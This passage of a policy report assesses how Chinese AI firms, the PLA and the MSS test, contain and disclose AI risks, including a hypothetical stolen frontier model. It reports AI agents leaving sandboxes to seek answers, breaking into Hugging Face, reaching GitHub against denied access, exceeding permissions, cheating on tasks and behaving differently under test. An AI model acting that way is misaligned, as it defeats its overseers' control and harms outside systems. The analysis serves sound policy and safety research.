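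The American labs therefore aren't a standard of good containment. The two countries differ more clearly in how outsiders learned of incidents. The public learned of the July break-in from Hugging Face, the victim, before OpenAI published its account, and in August a government institute noticed the problem and told the company. No comparable disclosure by a victim or government tester has yet come out of China.

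### How much the silence can show

None of the Chinese papers Colville examined describes an agent breaking out of a properly configured sandbox or damaging the systems of anyone outside the company. Outside evaluators have produced no evidence of either, and the Reuters review found no Chinese agent that had escaped to the wider internet on its own.

DeepSeek's case comes closest to a break-out from a secure sandbox. Its agent reached GitHub even though the company had denied it access. Colville does not count this as a break-out because other channels were open. A stricter reader might, so the claim that there have been no break-outs depends partly on the definition.

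One explanation for the absence of break-outs is that Chinese models are not yet good enough at hacking. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters in September that Chinese developers might need further advances before they encountered such cases. Kimi K3's results in the AISI and CAISI tests fit this explanation, as does an estimate, which a foreign diplomat attributed to CAC officials, that the model is about three to six months behind the leading American ones. If the estimate is right, this explanation will soon no longer apply.

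Break-outs may also have happened without anyone announcing them. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that incidents in China "might not be publicly reported". Serious incidents go to the authorities, and neither the company nor the victim has to tell the public. Colville adds that public information about emergencies of all kinds has declined under Xi Jinping.

A model may have a behaviour that its developer didn't report. Moonshot described the trouble it had controlling Kimi K3 in training but did not mention that the model would leave a sandbox to look for answers, as it did when Frontier's sandbox had a way out. Outsiders cannot tell whether Moonshot never saw the behaviour, which would be a gap in its testing, or saw it and left it out, which would be a gap in its reporting.

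The lack of reports is a reason to doubt that a Chinese company's agent has carried out a large attack abroad, but only a weak reason to think that agents have stayed contained inside China. An American or European business would be free to announce a break-in, as Hugging Face did, provided it could work out where the agent came from. A victim inside China would have less freedom to do so and perhaps less inclination.

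### Z.ai's vulnerability ledger

Z.ai said its ledger of the flaws GLM-5.3 had found listed only those already public, which would seem to comply with China's disclosure rules. The company later removed the ledger from its website, where it now says future findings will appear in the state's vulnerability databases, at least one of which has links to the MSS.

Colville thinks the change shows that even a company that wants to disclose needs the government's permission. That is plausible, but Z.ai may have acted on an order, on advice or on its own guess about what officials would prefer. Any of these would mean the state can reduce what a company discloses, though an order would show firmer control than a guess.

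The change makes Z.ai harder to check. With a ledger, outsiders could compare the company's claim of nearly 2,500 flaws with the individual entries and see how quickly it reported the flaws to the people who could fix them. A state database allows these checks only if it identifies the flaws that GLM-5.3 found. Z.ai may be reporting flaws as carefully as before, but it now faces less of the outside scrutiny that was supposed to distinguish a company from the PLA or the MSS.

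### Publishing weights as a safety decision

When a company publishes a model's weights, it gives up protections such as monitoring, filters and bans on abusive users, which AISI notes require control over access. Anyone who downloads the model can also undo its training to refuse harmful requests, and the company can't recall the copies if it later discovers a dangerous ability.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 after the two weeks of tests it had planned. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls this a temporary guardrail, in contrast to OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks. The delay gave defenders two weeks to prepare, while registration lets the developer cut off an attacker for as long as the model is in use.

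Publishing weights also has safety benefits. Outsiders can run an open-weight model on their own machines, repeat one another's tests and study its internal workings without the company's permission. They can do less when the developer controls access. AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, and they ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

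The lack of refusals that worried SaferAI can also help defenders. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because the guardrails on American models interfered with the forensic work.

Inspection by outsiders helps most when someone can still correct the faults they find, as Z.ai can when it trains the next GLM model. It helps least with dangerous skills, because the copies already in circulation keep them. The case for publishing a model therefore gets weaker as models improve at hacking, and Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that the company partly accepts this.

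Companies that publish weights may also come to rely on outsiders to find problems their own testers missed. Z.ai and Moonshot would lose that help if they had a stolen model and kept it secret.

### Evidence of care behind closed doors

The companies appear to be doing more safety work internally than they publish. Chinese companies including Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi have begun to set up internal teams that specialise in safety evaluation, according to the Arabic-language news site El Balad's summary of the Reuters report. After an incident prompted Z.ai to review its security, the company said it welcomed scrutiny, but none of Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot answered Reuters' questions. Setting up these teams suggests that the companies are investing in safety, but it doesn't show whether the teams can delay a release.

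If Moonshot gave an independent evaluator its dated internal test records from before July 2026, the evaluator could check whether its testers already knew that Kimi K3 would leave a sandbox to look for answers, and what they had done about it. If they knew and had tightened the company's own sandboxes, Moonshot was more careful than its papers suggest. If they first learned of it from Frontier, the papers probably give a fair picture of its testing. The security partners who tested GLM-5.3 could provide similar evidence about Z.ai by publishing what they found and what the company changed before it released the weights.

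The CAC could help by publishing a count of the AI incidents companies have reported to it, even without naming the companies. Former employees are another possible source, and American laboratories have had to respond to public claims by theirs, but many Chinese companies have no policy to protect whistleblowers. For the question of a stolen model, the most relevant records would be about agents that a company uses only in-house. If staff test and monitor these agents as closely as the models the company sells, they are careful even when no customer or regulator is watching.

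## What is known about care in the PLA's AI work

Outsiders cannot test a model on a military network, so they have to judge how careful the PLA is from what it and the people around it publish. Most of the evidence comes from procurement notices, official statements, and articles and patent applications by military researchers.

All of this material is biased. An officer writing a procurement notice describes a product in enough detail for companies to bid, and has little reason to explain how the army will test it or who may use it. Researchers can point out weaknesses in a journal, but open criticism of the PLA could damage their careers, and many do not know what its secret projects have achieved. Officials who talk to foreigners about military AI want China to look responsible.

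None of the material is classified. The PLA would almost certainly keep any work on a stolen frontier model secret, so the published documents can show its ordinary habits with AI but not how it would run that work.

### What the PLA wants to buy

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal (RFPs) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The three researchers, from Georgetown University's CSET, used keywords and a language model to find these notices in a larger collection and translate them. They then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

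The PLA wanted software for its commanders that would gather news, social media posts and business data to predict social unrest or political tension. It also wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of its targeting requests were for software to find, identify and track targets, especially ships and submarines. A few were for software to assess damage after a strike.

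Much of the surveillance equipment was for the PLA's own bases. One notice was for over 1,000 cameras and more than 250 drones. Other notices were for propaganda tools, including a system for making deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio) from a library of material in at least ten languages, and portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet.

Most of these systems would not need a frontier model. Three come closest to what a stolen frontier model might do: a language model that collects information on people the PLA wants to influence, a simulator in which several agents practise tricking people into revealing secrets, and a platform that hunts for intruders on a network and traces them to their source. A model that refused to deceive people would be unsuitable for some of this work, so the PLA would have a reason to remove some of a stolen model's refusals, as a Chinese company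 might.

The budgets in the notices were mostly small, and many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues think that many of the notices were for prototypes from which the PLA did not expect much. They found no requests for major weapons. A cheap prototype is a sensible way to find out whether a system works before anyone depends on it, so the short deadlines need not mean that the PLA was careless. Its care depends on what it does with the prototypes after delivery, and Probasco and colleagues had no data on how the systems performed in tests or whether the PLA adopted them.

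PLA officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields and model enemy behaviour, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. This is one of the safer uses, since a bad answer in a simulation harms nobody unless a commander acts on it.

### Accuracy targets and human approval

Some of the notices that Probasco and colleagues describe contain requirements that a buyer could check on delivery:

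| Product | What the PLA specified |
|---|---|
| Face-recognition cameras | Fewer than one erroneous capture in 10 million, and up to 97 per cent accuracy from a picture of the side of the face |
| Vehicle tracking | Follow at least 350 vehicles at once in real time |
| Shared battlefield network | Fast responses and highly reliable communications |
| Deepfake detector | Four detection models and three benchmark datasets |
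| Cyber defence platform | Withstand attacks and provide technical verification |

These requirements suggest that the PLA cares whether a product works. Those for the deepfake detector come closest to a proper testing arrangement, because the supplier has to deliver data for measuring the models as well as the models. But a camera could meet its accuracy target and still have a security flaw, and an agent could complete every task in a trial and still take unauthorised actions. A buyer would need other tests to find these faults.

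Probasco and colleagues quote no clause that requires a person to approve a system's recommendations, or that requires a supplier to test for dangerous capabilities or loss of control. This is only weak evidence that the PLA has no such requirements, because the researchers were studying which capabilities the PLA wanted, quote short extracts, and do not say they searched for safety clauses. The PLA could also set such requirements in internal regulations that apply to every purchase, in which case individual notices would not have to repeat them.

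In a few cases, the notices do give people a role. One set of requests was for charts of network traffic that would help human operators notice anomalies and make better decisions. The cyber defence platform was supposed to help operators decide how to respond to an intruder. Most of the targeting software would not choose or fire a weapon, which leaves those decisions to a person or another system.

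It is harder to say how effective a safeguard a person's approval would be. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees AI that supports decisions as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. The Decoder adds that China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and fear that a fast-moving conflict could overwhelm it. Officers may not feel free to overrule software that their superiors bought because they doubted the officers' judgement.

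Another problem is that AI can work too fast for people to check it. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a system built on a DeepSeek model assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take military planners 48 hours. The claim appears in QOSHE's copy of *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), an article that the policy analyst Charles Sun wrote for The Diplomat. Nobody could check that many assessments in the middle of a battle, so the officer in charge would have to trust the system or look at a small sample of its work.

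### Guarding against spies and leaks

The notices contain better evidence about one part of safety practice, the protection of a model's weights. None of the notices that Probasco and colleagues describe mentions weights, but many concern the physical and human security needed to protect them. The PLA asked for fingerprint scanners, face recognition at gates, inspection of the underside of vehicles, intrusion alarms, signal jammers and electromagnetic shielding.

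The PLA also wanted tools to monitor people. One notice described a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of individuals for gambling, gaming and the use of software to bypass China's internet controls. Another was for a system that would score people by the number or severity of the dangerous websites on which they had registered, including loan and adult sites that could expose them to blackmail. Probasco and colleagues could not always tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians, but they think the PLA may have been looking for insider threats. An AI developer that feared an employee might sell its model weights would worry about the same debts and secrets, though few companies could investigate their staff so intrusively.

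The PLA is less secretive when it needs help from outside. Probasco and colleagues were struck by how openly it described sensitive projects in space, cyber operations and propaganda, probably because it wanted to attract commercial suppliers. An earlier CSET study found that close to three-quarters of 338 organisations supplying AI-related products to the PLA reported no state ownership. If the PLA needed a small company to adapt a stolen model or build the computers for it, the security of the model's weights would depend on how well that company protected them.

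### Doubts among Chinese defence researchers

The Chinese journal articles that Bresnick reviewed give a better idea of what worries people who work on military AI. He read 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using the technology. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of those, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16. Most of the rest came from civilian universities or gave no affiliation.

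Many of the authors complained that they could not explain why an AI system gave a particular answer, and some thought this especially dangerous in nuclear command or early warning. Others wrote that AI was unreliable and easy to deceive. One concern was that humans might not be able to fully control AI systems, which could endanger society. Some authors feared that AI-enabled weapons would spread to terrorists, which is a reason to guard a model unrelated to keeping an advantage over the United States.

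Their criticisms of testing are the most relevant to a stolen model. Some pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet in war. Tests are expensive and can themselves cause accidents, and the PLA lacked common standards for them. Several wanted suppliers to test each component separately and then the whole system, because a drone that works alone may fail in a swarm. Others proposed standard datasets for testing missiles and special sites for testing unmanned equipment.

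The PLA also lacks realistic data. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and some authors thought its exercises were too mild to show how a system would behave in a war. Experts at a naval academy added that some military data exists only on paper. A stolen language model would already have general knowledge, so the PLA would need less data to make it useful. But the PLA would still need realistic data to test the model's advice to a commander, and good results on records of peacetime exercises might give false confidence.

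Some Chinese researchers also warned that an enemy could sabotage a system by contaminating its training data or tampering with its algorithms, and that armies cannot be sure whether someone has already penetrated their networks. These fears would apply especially to a stolen American model, since an adversary would have trained it. A cautious laboratory would search it for hidden triggers before relying on it. That search might also reveal unwanted behaviour that nobody had planted, such as an agent cheating on its tasks or exceeding its permissions, but a team looking for American sabotage could easily miss such behaviour.

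These articles are old for a fast-moving field. ChatGPT appeared in the last weeks of the period Bresnick covered, so the authors were mostly thinking about drones, missiles and image recognition. Because criticising the PLA is risky, Bresnick treated a recommendation that China improve something as a sign that the author considered it weak. That inference is reasonable, but some recommendations may only have been ideas for further research. He found that the authors' doubts about trustworthy AI largely matched those of the US Department of Defense, so the doubts alone do not show that the PLA is unusually careful or careless.

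### Military research on DeepSeek

More recent evidence concerns language models. For *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, Cheung and Lau (2025) examined procurement documents and papers by Chinese military academies and defence institutes. They found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025 that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny fraction of the roughly 25,000 notices that the PLA's purchasing website carries every day, but they show that the PLA was seeking to buy such tools as well as writing about the models.

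Supporters at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that DeepSeek's design used about 40 percent less energy in training than GPT-4-class systems and produced equally accurate results. Others valued its ability to run on Chinese chips and on platforms with little power or a poor connection, such as drones. These are good reasons for an army to want a model, but they do not show that it is safe.

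Other researchers, at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy, had found faults in DeepSeek's models, according to Cheung and Lau. They considered R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. They thought V3 was more suitable but less capable of deep reasoning, and noted that it sometimes gave unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The size comparison is odd because DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the full versions are the same size. The researchers may have had smaller versions in mind. Others can't repeat the work without knowing which version they used.

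Some of the best evidence of care in the PLA's work with language models is a military academy's report of aggressive target assignments. Its researchers examined more than the model's speed, noticed that its advice could be dangerous and published the finding. Evaluations by defence institutes also recorded uneven response times and results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain. But some of the tests used samples too small to support firm conclusions. A test of 20 attempts, for example, would probably miss a fault that makes a model choose targets badly once in 500.

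Institutions that supported DeepSeek wanted the military to verify its claimed advantages and people to keep authority over it. Analysts who worried about leaks and tampering recommended having several parties verify the model, watermarking it so that copies can be traced, and requiring multi-factor authentication. The watermarks and authentication would help protect a stolen model's weights and stop unauthorised people from using it, but they would do little if an authorised user's agent behaved badly.

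Cheung and Lau cite the same paper for these three measures and for the energy savings. In it, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology promoted DeepSeek as a way to improve military command. They evidently saw DeepSeek's risks as problems to manage during adoption rather than reasons to wait.

### Generative AI in military intelligence

Intelligence work is a likely use for a stolen language model, since analysts have to read, translate and summarise large amounts of material. In *Artificial Eyes*, a report for Recorded Future, an American company that tracks security threats, Haver (2025) studied the PLA's approach to using generative AI for intelligence work. She drew on articles in the army's newspaper, academic research, patent applications and procurement records. She judged that the PLA had probably bought generative AI for this work but that the extent of its use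 remained unclear.

Many of the warnings she found came from an information research centre at the Academy of Military Sciences. In February 2024, its researchers wrote that the limits of ChatGPT-like technology could have catastrophic consequences if the PLA built it into command systems. In a November 2023 article, others at the centre warned of data leaks, biased values, decisions that nobody could explain, and fake technical documents that an enemy might produce to mislead China. They also noted that training a model on state secrets was difficult.

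To deal with these risks, the 2023 article proposed that the PLA introduce generative AI gradually, have people and AI systems work through problems in turns, develop ways to trace and verify what the AI produces, and evaluate the technology's effectiveness after introducing it. Gradual introduction limits the damage from a mistake, and human review would catch some false reports. But an evaluation after introduction is too late to stop an agent that does something harmful on its first day, and finding that an agent is effective does not necessarily mean it can be controlled.

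In at least one case, researchers at the Academy acted on a concern about the accuracy of language models. In June 2024, a group from the Academy and two civilian universities wrote that existing models invented too many facts for direct use in intelligence drawn from public sources. The group had further trained a version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for this work. In December 2024, the Academy's information centre applied for a patent on a similar idea, a specialised model that would write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites.

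The PLA's researchers already take foreign models whose weights are public, find them inadequate, and adapt them to be more accurate and more useful to soldiers. The PLA might treat a stolen model the same way. Adapting a model could also weaken its refusals, even if nobody intended that, so a careful team would test it again afterwards.

Defence companies follow the same approach. In October 2024, a research academy belonging to Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, applied for a patent on a military model based on an open model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. The academy proposed training the model on intelligence from spies, intercepted signals and satellites as well as public sources. Military specialists would filter, check and add to part of the training data and update it periodically. This would be real quality control if the company carried it out, but a patent application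 doesn't show whether it did. Haver also warns that organisations that develop or sell such tools have a reason to exaggerate how well the tools work.

The PLA's eagerness raises doubts about how gradually it has introduced AI. Haver thinks it very likely that the PLA rapidly adopted DeepSeek's models in early 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 only that January. A few weeks or months might be enough to check a model that drafts summaries under supervision, but not for the thorough verification that some military researchers called for later that year.

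### Why worried articles are weak evidence of careful practice

Researchers who call for better testing are usually describing something they think the PLA does not do well enough, so these articles do not prove that it is cautious. Their complaints, if accurate, are evidence of poor practice, at least when they were writing. Any evidence that the PLA has since acted on them would be in its standards, budgets and test results, most of which it keeps secret.

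The authors may also have little influence on commanders, and Haver cautions that the articles she used do not necessarily represent official policy. Researchers who specialise in testing have reason to argue for more of it, and those who develop models have reason to promote their use. China's political climate could distort the picture in either direction. Censors might remove an article about a serious failure, making the PLA's systems look safer than they are, or secrecy might prevent an author from mentioning a successful testing programme, making the PLA look more careless than it is.

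These limits may affect which examples authors choose. To show that even the most advanced armies are vulnerable to cyberattacks, researchers linked to the PLA used a 2011 attack on American drones at an air base in Nevada. They may have had no Chinese case to discuss, or been unable to discuss it. Chinese companies disclose few incidents, but DeepSeek reported that its own agents had brought down some of its internal systems. A comparable admission by a PLA laboratory would be much better evidence of care than another article about the importance of control.

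The articles are strong evidence that the PLA is aware of the dangers, and they show that it has staff who could design relevant tests. If a laboratory at the Academy of Military Sciences received a stolen model, its staff would probably know that the model could invent facts, behave unpredictably or contain hidden sabotage, but a commander in a hurry to use the model might not ask them.

### Official pledges on military AI

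The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Chinese defence leaders have publicly committed to keeping weapons under human control. China set out its position more fully in a paper it submitted to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons in December 2021, calling on countries to improve their safety assessments of AI systems, keep weapons under human control and make sure people remain responsible for what the weapons do. It also wanted countries to avoid using immature technology that could have serious consequences, and to reduce the risk that military AI spreads.

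In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

China has been less willing to sign the documents from the international summits on responsible military AI. It endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed blueprint at the second, in Seoul in 2024, or the declaration at the third, in Spain in February 2026. The United States did not sign the 2026 declaration either, so declining to sign is not a reliable sign that a military is careless.

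The nuclear statement covers a single decision. The PLA could comply with it while using a stolen model to break into foreign networks, write propaganda or advise the commanders who make that decision. The promise of human control over weapons is broader, but whether it covers an agent that attacks computers is unclear, since governments disagree on whether such software is a weapon.

The 2021 paper is more relevant to a general-purpose model. A PLA laboratory that followed it would test a stolen model for safety, keep it out of important uses until it was mature, and protect its weights to prevent its spread. But the paper does not specify which tests to run or what result would count as a failure, and no outside body checks whether the PLA follows it. Zhipu's pledge in Seoul had the same weakness, but outsiders could at least see that the company had missed its deadline.

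### Procurement fraud and the trustworthiness of tests

Even strict testing requirements for AI systems would achieve little if suppliers could fake the results. The PLA's process for awarding contracts is a good place to look for such dishonesty because the army publishes some of the penalties it imposes.

The best-known case in AI involves Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company with 266 employees. It had clearance for classified projects, had won one of the biggest PLA contracts connected with DeepSeek, and said that Xi Jinping had viewed its products three times. On 8 February 2026, the purchasing department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force announced that 100 Trust had submitted falsified documents in a bid. According to Sun's article, the PLA barred the company, its legal representative and the agent who handled the bid from all military procurement for one year.

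Sun concludes that small companies can win contracts by exaggerating their abilities, because the PLA wants AI faster than it can verify suppliers' claims. The case partly supports him, and a company that lies to win a contract may also lie about a test. But the penalty concerned documents in a bid, not a faulty product, and Cheung and Lau describe 100 Trust's defence contracts as being for hardware. The case therefore gives reason to question the computers on which the PLA runs AI and the honesty of its suppliers, but it is not evidence that anyone faked a safety test of a model.

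SecurityWeek's *China's Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans* reports that Natto Thoughts, a research group that studies cyber threats, counted at least 21 penalties for misconduct in bidding between 2021 and 2026. The PLA has suspended or permanently barred more than a dozen leading cybersecurity companies since 2024. None of the penalties was for a product that failed. The PLA suspended TopSec, a pioneer of China's firewall industry, for alleged collusion over an army contract, and barred it for life in January 2026 after a two-year investigation.

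The rise in penalties could mean that fraud has increased or that the PLA has become better at catching it. Sun stresses that purges have removed more than 100 senior officers, many over corrupt procurement, and argues that this has weakened the bodies meant to oversee purchases. Eugenio Benincasa and Mei Danowski, who carried out the Natto Thoughts research, see the penalties as part of an effort to make procurement more professional. They point to new competitive bidding rules from 2024 and to the Cyberspace Force, which was responsible for six of the cases.

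Both accounts can be partly right. An army that investigates a major supplier for two years and then bars it for life is making a real effort to police its suppliers. But it had given classified work to companies it later punished, and Benincasa and Danowski believe it still depends heavily on the companies it has penalised. Many of the notices Probasco and colleagues studied also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes some promising newcomers but does not show that the remaining bidders are honest.

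A stolen model would avoid part of this problem, because the PLA would have the weights and could test them itself instead of relying on a supplier's description. The problem would return if the PLA hired a company to adapt the model, build an agent around it or certify that the agent was safe. The officers in charge would then need their own tests, and enough independence from the project's supporters to report a failure.

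### Evidence that would settle the matter

CSET's collection may already contain useful evidence. Probasco and colleagues had thousands of notices and invite questions about their sources, although the originals are no longer online. A researcher with access could search the Chinese texts for acceptance tests, limits on what a system may do without approval, and duties to report faults, and count how often they appear in requests for language models and agents. The PLA would look more careful than the published extracts suggest if such clauses were common, but the case that it neglects these dangers would be stronger if they were rare even in long, detailed notices.

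Evidence of what happened after delivery would be even more informative. Notices for follow-up contracts could show whether the PLA expanded a prototype within weeks or first paid someone else to evaluate it. A penalty for a dangerous or unreliable AI product, not just for a dishonest bid, would show that test results have consequences. The PLA's private list of early concerns about suppliers might already contain such cases.

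The strongest evidence of care would be an internal regulation of the Central Military Commission that requires tests for loss of control, together with records of a project that failed them. A commander could ignore the regulation, so the records would be needed to show whether testers can stop a system that a commander wants, and whether their authority extends to models that the PLA adapts from elsewhere. Bresnick has suggested that the United States and China discuss standards for testing military AI. In such talks, the PLA could describe how it tests an agent without revealing the agent's purpose, and American experts could judge whether the method would catch the failures they have seen in their own models.

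## What is known about the security services' AI work

Outsiders know even less about the MSS's use of AI than about the PLA's. Researchers can study thousands of PLA purchasing notices and a large military literature, but they have no comparable collection from the MSS.

Publications by the Ministry of State Security (MSS) are the most certain evidence, since nobody disputes who wrote them, but they are about other people's AI. Memos and files from contractors reveal more about what intelligence officers want, though they are few and mostly old. Cyber operations that foreign companies have traced to China show AI in use, but the companies have not named the MSS as the user. None of this evidence includes a test result, a rule for AI agents or an account of an accident inside the ministry.

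### Requests to contractors and leaked files

In December 2023 the New York Times reported, based on internal memos of meetings between MSS officers and technology contractors, that the officers had asked for an AI system to profile people in Beijing's embassy district. The officers already had surveillance cameras in the district but found them inadequate. They wanted a program that would combine the footage with number plates, phone data and contact lists, build a file on each person of interest, and help them choose targets and find their weak points.

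The memos are the clearest public link between the MSS and a particular use of AI, but they concern a request and do not prove that a contractor delivered the system or that it worked. The meetings took place during the pandemic, probably before capable chatbots were widely available. The newspaper's account describes what the officers wanted the system to do, but not how they would have checked its results.

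A stolen frontier model would suit the same job, because it could read intercepted messages and write the file. It might also falsely report a debt that made a diplomat look open to blackmail. An officer who acted on that error could expose himself as a spy, so the ministry has a practical reason to test the system for accuracy. The ministry has no such reason to preserve a model's tendency to refuse requests to pry into private lives, since the system is meant for prying.

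The files leaked from the contractor i-Soon in 2024 are good evidence of how security bureaus buy hacking services. But they mostly describe hacking and monitoring tools from before large language models were common, so they offer little evidence of how a contractor would test such a model.

Martin (2026) reports in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that more recent documents appear to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries, and potentially for training AI to support such attacks. He does not link the platform to the MSS or any other service.

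Such a platform could be used to test an agent's safety as well as to prepare attacks. Its operators could run the agent in a copy of a foreign network and check whether it kept to its target before using it on the real one. But a team that counted only successful break-ins might not notice that the agent had strayed outside the exercise.

### The espionage operation of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which hackers used the company's Claude model for much of the work of breaking into foreign organisations. It attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but Anthropic did not identify the MSS, the PLA or any other service as the sponsor. The description would fit an MSS bureau, a military unit or a contractor working for either.

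If the attribution is right, people working for the Chinese state were willing to give an agent a large role in a real operation. They also accepted the risk that an American company would watch them and close their accounts, which they could have avoided by using stolen weights. The case is weaker evidence of how carefully they controlled the agent, because Anthropic could see what the hackers asked Claude to do but not what their superiors had allowed or what checks they ran on their own machines.

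Some Chinese misuse of AI may have nothing to do with the state. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to search for vulnerabilities and found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. Martin notes that two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Attributing every such case to the MSS would make the ministry look more active and less disciplined than the evidence supports.

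### Public warnings about AI

The ministry says much more about the AI that others make than about its own. It has published warnings on its account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, since at least November 2023. In the November 2023 warning, it cited data leaks, cyberattacks, data manipulation and effects on the economy and the military, and called for tighter laws and a crackdown on crime, according to Cai in *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology*.

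The Ministry of State Security most often raises the risk of leaks. In June 2026 it warned about relay services, the intermediaries through which Chinese developers reach American models that are not officially available in China. It said that some of these services stored users' data without proper encryption, secretly substituted cheaper models or contained backdoors that could be used to spy on a developer's computer, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors*. In his September 2026 article, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, complained that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect Chinese secrets and that Chinese users give secrets away by entering them into foreign AI products, as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported.

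Chen put foreign influence first among his six risks. He wrote that "hostile forces" use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk, threatening China's political system and ideology. His second risk was cyberattack, and he cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new phase in which AI finds flaws on an industrial scale and AI systems are used against each other. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

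The other risks he listed were leaks, the use of technology controls by countries ahead in AI, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare. For the last, he pointed to the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, where he thought AI was moving from a supporting role to a key one. He argued that the side with the more precise algorithms would gain the initiative (Lianhe Zaobao quotes the passage). A minister who believes this has reason to want reliable systems and to want them before his rivals have them.

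The ministry's August 2025 warning about polluted training data is its most relevant to how a model behaves. The ministry cited research in which harmful outputs rose by 11.2 per cent when 0.01 per cent of the training text was false (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*). It also described "recursive pollution", in which one model's false output becomes training material for the next, and gave mistaken medical diagnoses as a possible result. It proposed risk assessments, systematic data cleaning and closer supervision of data sources.

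These are sensible precautions for someone training a model, but a stolen model has already been trained. The ministry's published advice doesn't cover how to search such a model for planted faults.

### Loss of control and the ministry's own systems

The ministry came closest to discussing loss of control on 5 August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. China Central Television's *警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做* (2026) described the break-in as an AI getting out of control and warned that AI might evade any permission or barrier to complete its task. It blamed closed models in particular, because their users cannot supervise what happens inside them.

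But the broadcaster attributed only the last part of its report, a set of safety tips for users, to the MSS. The warning about loss of control comes earlier, so the wording may be the ministry's or the reporter's. The ministry advised people not to use foreign AI tools of unknown origin, not to believe unverified content, and never to put classified material into an online AI tool. It also told them to give AI tools as few permissions on their devices as possible. Limiting permissions is a basic form of containment that an MSS officer running an AI agent could also use.

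Someone who steals a closed model's weights can record its internal calculations, which an ordinary customer cannot do. By the broadcaster's argument against closed models, the MSS could therefore supervise a stolen Claude better than a rented one. It would still need people who could interpret the recordings, and even researchers at the companies that build these models find that difficult.

Chen does not list loss of control among his six risks. The closest is his fifth, on social governance, which includes opaque algorithms, poisoned data and the difficulty of assigning responsibility for automated decisions, according to ET Net's *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰* (2026). His concern there is bias and public trust, not an agent that resists its operators. The omission is noticeable because he was writing in the CAC's magazine, and a day later the CAC released its framework, which names loss of control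 as a core risk.

Chen did not warn of human extinction or ask Chinese companies to slow down, according to Antena 3's *„Amenință direct securitatea noastră”. Agenția de spionaj a Chinei avertizează despre riscurile*, which cited the Financial Times. The Antena 3 report also called Chen's article the ministry's first public statement on AI, but the ministry had issued notices on AI since 2023. According to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, Chen saw the dangers mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

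Martin points out that Chen did not address China's use of AI in cyberattacks, which Beijing routinely denies carrying out. Chen's remedies also seem to be meant for organisations other than the MSS. He called for an AI security supervision platform, regular guidance for companies and government departments, stronger security reviews, and laws covering AI from research to use. A law covering research could close the gap that lets companies keep in-house models out of the filing system. In the published summaries of his article, Chen does not say whether such a law or platform would cover the MSS's own models.

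These texts are meant to alert the public to enemies and to ask for more powers and better coordination. An intelligence service would not normally use them to discuss how its own tools might fail, so the texts do not show that the ministry ignores loss of control.

### The testing centre, the vulnerability database and the think tank

The MSS also has a role in civilian cybersecurity, though it seldom acts there under its own name. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center tests the security of computer products, and foreign researchers generally identify it as part of the ministry. The centre openly runs the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security, a public catalogue of software flaws.

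In 2017 Recorded Future, the security company that published Haver's study of the PLA, found that the database usually listed new flaws faster than its American counterpart but was slow to list some serious ones, including flaws that hackers linked to China were exploiting. It concluded that the ministry was probably assessing these flaws for its own operations before the database listed them. In 2018 it reported that the database's operators had changed the dates on many of the late entries, which hid the delay.

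If the researchers are right, the centre gives the ministry access to people who test products for a living. They know how to look for hidden ways into a system, and could check the software around a stolen model for them. They also see exploitable flaws before the public does. China's reporting rules already send many flaws to the state, and a stolen model that was good at finding flaws would give the ministry its own source of them.

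The ministry's testing expertise would carry over only partly to agents, because a model, unlike a firewall, may behave differently when it is being tested. It is also unclear whether the ministry's hackers have to show their tools to its testers. If they don't, a provincial bureau could run a stolen model for months without anyone at the centre examining it.

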